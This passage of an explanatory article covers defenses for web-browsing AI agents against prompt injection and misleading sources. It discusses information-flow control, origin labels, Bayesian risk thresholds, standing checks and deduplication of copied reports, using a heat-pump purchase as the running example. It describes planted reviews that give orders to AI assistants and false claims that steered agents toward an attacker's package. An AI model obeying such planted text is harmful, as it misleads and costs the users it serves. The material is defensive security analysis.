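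The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before placing the order, it checks the values against a security policy, which might require the seller and delivery address to come from the user. If the program had taken the address from the web page, the interpreter could block the order or ask the homeowner to approve it. It would do the same whether the page belonged to a famous newspaper or an unknown blog.

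With these guarantees, agents complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The first version of the CaMeL paper reported 67% instead of 77%.

CaMeL can't verify the price. Suppose the page lists the heat pump at £2,900 but the shop charges £3,400 at checkout. The second model returns 2,900, which is a number in the permitted field, and the program places the order. CaMeL has a stricter setting that also tracks which actions depend on an untrusted comparison, so a policy could require approval for this order. Checking the final bill would also catch the false price, but neither safeguard would show that the manufacturer had understated the noise level.

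Open-ended browsing is also harder to plan in advance than a task with fixed tools. The planner can write a program to read an email and save an attachment, but it can't predict which button an unfamiliar shop will display next. Google says Chrome's critic is only partly inspired by CaMeL, and Chrome's main planner still reads web pages.

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may see it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the less trusted label and the tighter limit on readers. If it combines a homeowner's private address with a sentence from a public review, the result is untrusted and private. A policy can then prevent the agent from sending that text to a stranger or using it to decide where to send something else.

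The planner in FIDES can keep making decisions as results arrive. To avoid exposing the planner to hostile text, FIDES can store a page out of its view and have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the page. If the answer can only be yes or no, an attacker has little room to pass an instruction to the planner. The attacker can still cause a wrong answer, such as "yes" when the isolated model is asked whether the heat pump is quiet.

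### Building the labels into the model

CaMeL and FIDES enforce their rules in software outside the model. ASIDE instead changes how a model represents data. A newer design, described in *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026), goes further by giving the model four origin labels, called "rings". Ring 0 is for the operator's instructions, ring 1 for the model's earlier output, ring 2 for the user's messages and ring 3 for outside text such as web pages. The application assigns the labels, so the model doesn't have to infer a token's origin from its wording.

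The design adds a learned vector for the ring to each token's representation. It also changes attention, the calculation that determines how much one token draws on another. An ordinary model gives each pair of tokens a score based on their content. The modified score, in simplified form, is

content score + b(ring of the token drawing information, ring of the token supplying it)

The model learns a separate value of b for each pair of rings. This value becomes strongly negative when the model's own output draws on ring 3, but stays near zero when it draws on the user's messages. If b were −3, for example, a web token's weight before normalisation would be about 5% of its value at b = 0. Training first teaches the model what the rings mean, then how to use outside text without obeying instructions in it.

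In tests on four sets of injections, attacks almost never succeeded, and the model followed ordinary instructions about as well as the original model did. It also resisted attackers who could inspect its internals and adapt their attacks. But the labels record only the immediate origin of text. If the model copies a planted instruction into its own notes, the copy would normally belong to ring 1, unless the application also tracks where the notes came from.

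Ring 3 contains the manufacturer's specifications, the honest blog and the rival's fake review, all with the same label. The label keeps the agent from following instructions in any of them, but it doesn't help the model decide which noise figure to believe.

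## How should reputation and content be combined before an agent acts?

A site's record and a detector's verdict are both evidence about whether a page is hostile, and probability theory gives a rule for combining them. It uses odds, the chance that a page is hostile divided by the chance that it is harmless:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the site's record. The likelihood ratio comes from the detector and measures how much more often hostile pages get a particular verdict than harmless pages do.

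Suppose a detector catches 90% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, like all the site and cost figures in the worked examples below, but the small detector in the BrowseSafe++ tests had similar rates. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 90% / 1%, so it multiplies the odds that a page is hostile by 90. The detector leaves 10% of hostile pages and 99% of harmless ones unflagged, so the ratio for an unflagged page is 10% / 99%, or about 0.101, which divides the odds by about ten.

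Now suppose that one page in a million is hostile on site A, and one in a thousand on site B.

| Page | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the page is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, not flagged | 1 to 999,999 | 0.101 | 0.00001% |
| Site A, flagged | 1 to 999,999 | 90 | 0.009% |
| Site B, not flagged | 1 to 999 | 0.101 | 0.010% |
| Site B, flagged | 1 to 999 | 90 | 8.3% |

The flagged page on A is slightly less likely to be hostile than the unflagged page on B, because the sites' records differ by a factor of about 1,000 and the verdicts by a factor of only about 890. A filter that blocked every flagged page would treat a 0.009% risk the same as an 8.3% risk.

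### When the agent should stop and ask

Whether 0.009% is an acceptable risk depends on what the agent is about to do. Suppose it can either carry on or stop and ask the user. If it carries on and the page is hostile, the user loses M. If it asks and the page is harmless, the needless question costs Q. With p as the chance that the page is hostile, carrying on has an expected cost of p × M and asking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Q. The agent should ask when the first is larger, which means when

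p / (1 − p) > Q / M

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this threshold and shows that a bank can be right to refuse a card payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one, because that annoys the customer. If it approves a payment, it earns 2% of the amount when the payment is legitimate and loses the full amount when it is fraudulent. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 15.5%, and a $3,000 payment when it exceeds 2.6%.

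If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a needless question, the agent should ask when the odds exceed 1 to 10,000, or about 0.01%. It therefore accepts the flagged page on A without asking, but asks about the unflagged page on B. The answers change with the task. A miss might be only as bad as 100 needless questions if the agent is just summarising a page, but as bad as a million if it is sending a password.

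| | Summarise the page | Order a heat pump | Send a password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask if the risk exceeds | 0.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Site A, not flagged | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |
| Site A, flagged | Carry on | Carry on | Ask |
| Site B, not flagged | Carry on | Ask | Ask |
| Site B, flagged | Ask | Ask | Ask |

Some of these results are very close. If one page in 1,100 on site B were hostile instead of one in 1,000, the unflagged page would also pass the test for the heat-pump order. Nobody knows a website's rate of hostile pages that precisely, so the calculation is more useful for setting a policy than for deciding borderline cases.

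A miss also costs less on average than the price of the heat pump, because the attack may not work on the agent's model and the homeowner may approve the order even if the agent asks. Suppose the heat pump costs £3,000, the attack works one time in ten, and the homeowner would spot the problem half the time. Asking about a hostile page then saves £150 on average. If a needless question wastes 10p worth of the homeowner's time, the ratio of the two costs is 1,500 rather than 30,000, and the unflagged page on B passes.

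An agent can also send doubtful pages to a slower reviewer. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested this at eBay with illustrative penalties of 1 for a false alarm, 100 for a miss and 0.5 for a review. With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, the agent would allow pages with a risk below 0.5%, block those above 50% and send the rest for review.

The reviewer, GPT-5.5, flagged 98.6% of the harmless examples used for calibration when set to miss as few attacks as possible. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the whole system had to send over 91.8% of inputs to the reviewer, and it then blocked more than 40% of the harmless ones. Attacks made up 88% of the test set, so the share of inputs needing review could be quite different on the web.

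### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Most websites have no measured rate of hostile pages, so an agent might start from the average for the whole web. The census by Khodayari and colleagues found about one hostile page in 124,000. At that rate, 12.4 million pages would include 100 hostile ones. The hypothetical detector would catch 90 of them and also flag about 124,000 harmless pages, so only one flag in roughly 1,400 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag only one harmless page in about 138,000.

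Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer network that produced a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on about one entry in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm. OpenAI has a similar worry about frequent warnings to an agent's user.

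*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) argues that detectors for agents should therefore be compared at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%. At that rate, the four detectors that Lan and colleagues tested caught only 0.9 to 12.5% of attacks. The best would have a likelihood ratio of 12.5, so a flagged page on site B would be 1.2% likely to be hostile rather than 8.3%. A flag from the worst would be no evidence of an attack.

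Some detectors report a probability instead of a simple flag. Developers can't use that number directly either, because it already includes a base rate, usually the share of hostile examples in the training data. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of hostile and harmless pages gives a page on site B a 90% chance of being hostile. The training odds were 1 to 1, so the page's text has a likelihood ratio of 9. Combining that ratio with B's prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 gives the page about a 0.9% chance of being hostile.

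Elkan proves a formula for this correction. It assumes that only the mix of hostile and harmless pages has changed, that each kind looks the same on the new site as in training, and that the detector's probabilities were accurate to begin with. One of the detectors in the eBay tests gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of about 1%.

### Attackers choose the site and the wording together

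The examples so far use the same detection rates for both sites. But an attacker who works to get text onto a respected site also has good reason to polish the wording. Suppose the detector catches only 30% of the hostile pages on site A. The likelihood ratio for an unflagged page is then 70% / 99%, or 0.71, so the absence of a flag lowers the odds that the page is hostile by less than a third instead of by nine tenths.

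Harmless pages differ between sites too. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on text like its training data but wrongly flagged about a third of harmless text on security topics. If a detector caught 90% of attacks on a security news site and flagged 33% of its harmless articles, a flag there would have a likelihood ratio of only 2.7.

The odds rule still works in these cases, but it needs the likelihood ratio for pages on that particular site. Few sites have enough confirmed attacks to measure this ratio. A developer can at least test the detector separately on broad groups of pages, such as reviews, product pages and security articles.

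Two scores can also be dependent because a system calculates one from the other. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes a filter that gives each span of text a trust score. The filter calculates this score from the output of an injection classifier, without any information about the source. If a developer treated the classifier's flag and a low trust score as independent evidence and multiplied the odds by 90 twice, the flagged page on site A would appear 0.8% likely to be hostile instead of 0.009%.

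Gmail's sender scores partly reflected its content filter's earlier verdicts, so the two were not fully independent. A naive Bayes classifier has the same weakness because it treats every feature as independent, even when they aren't. Elkan notes that its probabilities are usually too extreme but that it still tends to rank examples correctly. It is therefore better to choose the stopping point by testing the combined score on real cases than by trusting the stated probability.

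### Scoring reviews separately from their site

Site A's record mostly describes pages its operator wrote. Suppose only 1% of its pages show customer reviews, but these include all of its hostile pages. One page in a million is hostile across the site, but the rate among review pages is one in 10,000. If attackers also concentrate on expensive products, the rate might be one in 1,000 for pages of heat-pump reviews, and the detector might catch only 30% of those hostile pages because of how they are worded.

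| Page on site A | Share hostile | Attacks caught | Risk if flagged | Risk if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any page | 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 0.009% | 0.00001% |
| Page of reviews | 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.89% | 0.001% |
| Page of heat-pump reviews | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 2.9% | 0.07% |

An unflagged page of heat-pump reviews on site A, the respected site, is now seven times as risky as an unflagged page on site B. The agent should ask a question before making a purchase based on the page, although the page would have passed easily if the same calculation had used A's overall record.

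A developer should score text by who could have written it. A site operator's record is a reasonable guide to the operator's own pages, but reviews, adverts and job listings posted by others need separate prior odds. Khodayari and colleagues make a similar distinction when they count injections. They consider hosts the more meaningful unit for operators' injections, but where many independent contributors share a host, they also count pages.

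Judging smaller units, such as single reviews, also has practical advantages. The agent can discard a doubtful review without asking anybody, and losing one harmless review out of several hundred barely affects the homeowner. The agent can therefore discard a review even when the risk is much too low to justify an interruption. An agent that rejects the whole page is also easy to abuse, because a rival could plant an obvious injection in a review so that shopping agents skip the product.

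A detector that checks a page in pieces, as BrowseSafe does, needs a stricter threshold than one that checks the whole page at once, because false alarms add up across the pieces. In an example from *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a 1% false-alarm rate per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. To keep the rate at 1% per document, the detector could wrongly flag only about one window in 40,000.

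### Sites without a record

A new site has no record from which to estimate the prior odds, and a careless estimate can lead an agent to block it. Laplace smoothing, a standard correction for small samples, adds one hostile and one harmless page to the counts. For a site with no history, it gives a 50% chance that a page is hostile. After 48 clean pages, the average number per host in the census, the estimate is still 2%, which is far too high for an ordinary website.

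It is better to start from the average for similar new sites and let the site's own pages gradually replace it. If one page in 10,000 on such sites is hostile, a developer could use

estimated rate = (0.01 + hostile pages found) / (100 + pages checked)

The estimate starts at one in 10,000 and falls to one in 14,800 after 48 clean pages. If one of the 48 is hostile, it rises to about one in 150. The developer can change how fast the estimate moves by multiplying 0.01 and 100 by the same factor.

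With the original detector, an unflagged page on a new site would have a 0.001% chance of being hostile, which is low enough for the agent to use it when summarising or choosing a heat pump, but not when sending a password. A flagged page would have a 0.89% chance, so the agent would ask before making a purchase. New sites could therefore reach readers before building a record, and would need a good record only for the most sensitive actions.

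A new site should still start with a worse rate than an established one, to discourage whitewashing. The starting rate can also depend on the kind of site. A week-old shop that asks for a bank transfer belongs in a different group from a blog with several years of archived posts.

### Limiting a source to certain claims

The calculation so far covers only whether a page is hostile. An honest source can still be unreliable on some subjects, and a seller with a spotless record may lie about a competitor. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied this in software package catalogues. In their attack, a publisher adds a false sentence to its own package description, for example that a rival package is no longer being developed, and a coding agent then picks the publisher's package. An injection detector lets the sentence through because it contains no instruction, and a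 check of the source's identity does too because the publisher is using its own account.

A source's entitlement to make a particular claim is called its "standing". A publisher has standing to describe its own package, but it has standing to describe someone else's only if the catalogue has authorized it to make that kind of claim. A language model identifies the subject of each sentence in a description, and ordinary software then compares that subject with the account that published the description. If the publisher lacks standing, the system removes the sentence without having to check whether it is true, and the agent decides again.

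This stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had worked on two undefended models, and it changed none of 348 choices between honest packages. On thirteen other models, the attack succeeded in about half of all decisions, and removing the sentence stopped about nine-tenths of those successful attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all 24 attacks, while Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's package in 10 of 24.

Telling the model who had made the claim did not stop the attacks. Louck and colleagues rewrote every description as a quotation from its publisher, and all 72 attacks still succeeded. The model would repeat that the publisher had made the claim, then reason as if it were established. When they added a warning that nobody had verified such statements, 51 still succeeded. A developer who wants a source's record to affect the outcome should therefore mention it in the prompt and also have software act on it.

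Checking standing doesn't catch lies sellers tell about their own products. If a manufacturer understated the noise level of its own heat pump, the check would let the figure through because the manufacturer has standing to describe that product. The check would also remove a true warning about a dangerous fault unless the catalogue had given safety bodies standing to issue one.

Applied strictly on the open web, the rule would exclude every independent review, including the blog by someone who ran the heat pump for two winters, so it would need an exception for people who have used a product. A developer could have the agent accept owners' accounts of their own experience but not, for instance, their claims that a manufacturer had stopped making spare parts.

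### Whether agreeing sources are independent

When sources disagree, an agent will often look for others that confirm one side. The odds rule shows how much these extra sources can add. Suppose a comparison site is four times as likely to publish a heat pump's noise figure if it is right as if it is wrong, and the odds that the figure is right start at 1 to 1. One site makes the figure 80% likely to be right, and three sites that each measured the noise themselves make it 98% likely. But if all three copied the figure from the manufacturer, it is still only 80% likely.

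Partly dependent sources fall somewhere in between. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) gives a familiar formula for how many independent sources n equally correlated ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two sites. If ρ is 0.5, five sites count as about 1.7 independent ones, and even fifty count as fewer than two. The paper offers this only as an illustration, because the correlation is usually unknown. In the simulations in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), a calculation that assumed independence became increasingly overconfident as reports from one original source accumulated, while one that tracked the shared origin stayed close to accurate.

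Copying is common in the news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies in a labelled sample came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication.

In one test, Phi-4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note explaining that the three were reprints of one story made no significant difference to Phi-4, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) observed that an instruction about copies can also make a model give less weight to evidence that is not a copy.

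Removing the copies before they reach the model is more dependable. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real articles, then kept only one report from each group of detected copies. Phi-4's acceptance of false claims fell from at least 57% to 9%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Comparing the wording detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test checked whether the later article named any people, places or organisations that the earlier one lacked, since a rewrite rarely adds any. It detected most of the machine rewrites, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source. Neither method detects separate outlets that agree to tell the same lie.

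An agent can also trace each claim to its origin, which a grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) calls the "evidence root". Sites that repeat the same press release or datasheet share one root, while separate measurements or interviews count as different roots. A set of sources passes only if it has at least two roots.

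If the sites don't name their sources, shared mistakes can reveal copying. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier research that used shared false values to find websites that copy each other, and gave those sites less weight. Two sites that both list a heat pump's correct weight, 115 kg, may have checked it separately. If both list 1,150 kg, one has almost certainly copied the other or both have copied a third, so the agent should count their matching noise figures as one piece of evidence.

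### Where the feedback comes from

Prior odds and detection rates both have to come from past cases that someone has labelled correctly. A developer can learn little from the detector's own flags about a site where attacks are rare. In 10,000 pages, the invented detector would flag about 100 on a site with no hostile pages and about 109 on site B, and chance alone would often move either number by ten. The developer would need more than 100,000 pages to tell the two sites apart with any confidence.

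The labels therefore need to come from something other than the detector, such as confirmed thefts, disputed payments, returned goods or manual checks. If people check only flagged pages, they won't find what the detector missed, so they should also check a random sample of unflagged pages. A user's approval is weak evidence that a page was harmless, especially if the agent asks for approval often.

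Developers would also have to pool results across users, since a household may buy only one heat pump in fifteen years. They would then need to know which input caused a bad result. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influences a decision from what justifies it. If an agent kept only the links cited in its final answer, the developer might blame the manufacturer for a choice that a planted review had caused.

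### Applying this to the heat-pump purchase

The homeowner's agent can read all three pages from the start, since reading and summarising carry little risk. It should score the shop's reviews one by one and discard the review that gives orders to AI assistants. It should also discard any manufacturer's claims about another manufacturer's product. The unknown blog starts with the average record for new blogs and has no flag, so the agent can use it.

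The agent must then weigh the noise figure. Suppose one model in five is louder than its manufacturer claims, so the odds that this pump is loud start at 1 to 4. Posts like this one appear for 30% of loud models and 5% of quiet ones, which gives the post a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the chance that the pump is loud to 60%. But rivals might plant similar posts about another 10% of loud models and another 10% of quiet ones. The ratio would then be 40% / 15%, or about 2.7, and the chance that the pump is loud would be 40%.

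Three comparison sites that repeat the manufacturer's figure don't change the chance that the model is loud, because they all rely on the manufacturer's datasheet. A verified buyer's complaint about a hum is separate evidence. If such a complaint is three times as likely for a loud model as for a quiet one, it raises the chance from about 40% to 67%. A second complaint posted the same day in similar words might come from the same person, so the agent should give it little extra weight.

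The agent should not state that the pump is loud. Under the answer policy in *LaunderBench*, a first-hand report justifies saying who reported what, while second-hand claims call for hedging. The agent could tell the homeowner that the manufacturer lists 52 decibels but one owner and one verified buyer found the pump noisy. It could also suggest a pump that has been independently tested for noise.

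If the homeowner still wants this model, the agent should take the delivery address from the homeowner and the price from the shop's own checkout page, and use the reviews for neither. It will normally ask for confirmation before paying anyway, and adding a line about the noise reports is much less disruptive than a separate interruption. The agent can therefore mention doubts then that would not have justified a question earlier.

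After the pump is installed, the agent could ask the homeowner how loud it is. If it is louder than the manufacturer claimed, the agent should lower the manufacturer's score for noise figures but not for prices, and raise the blogger's score for first-hand reports about heat pumps.
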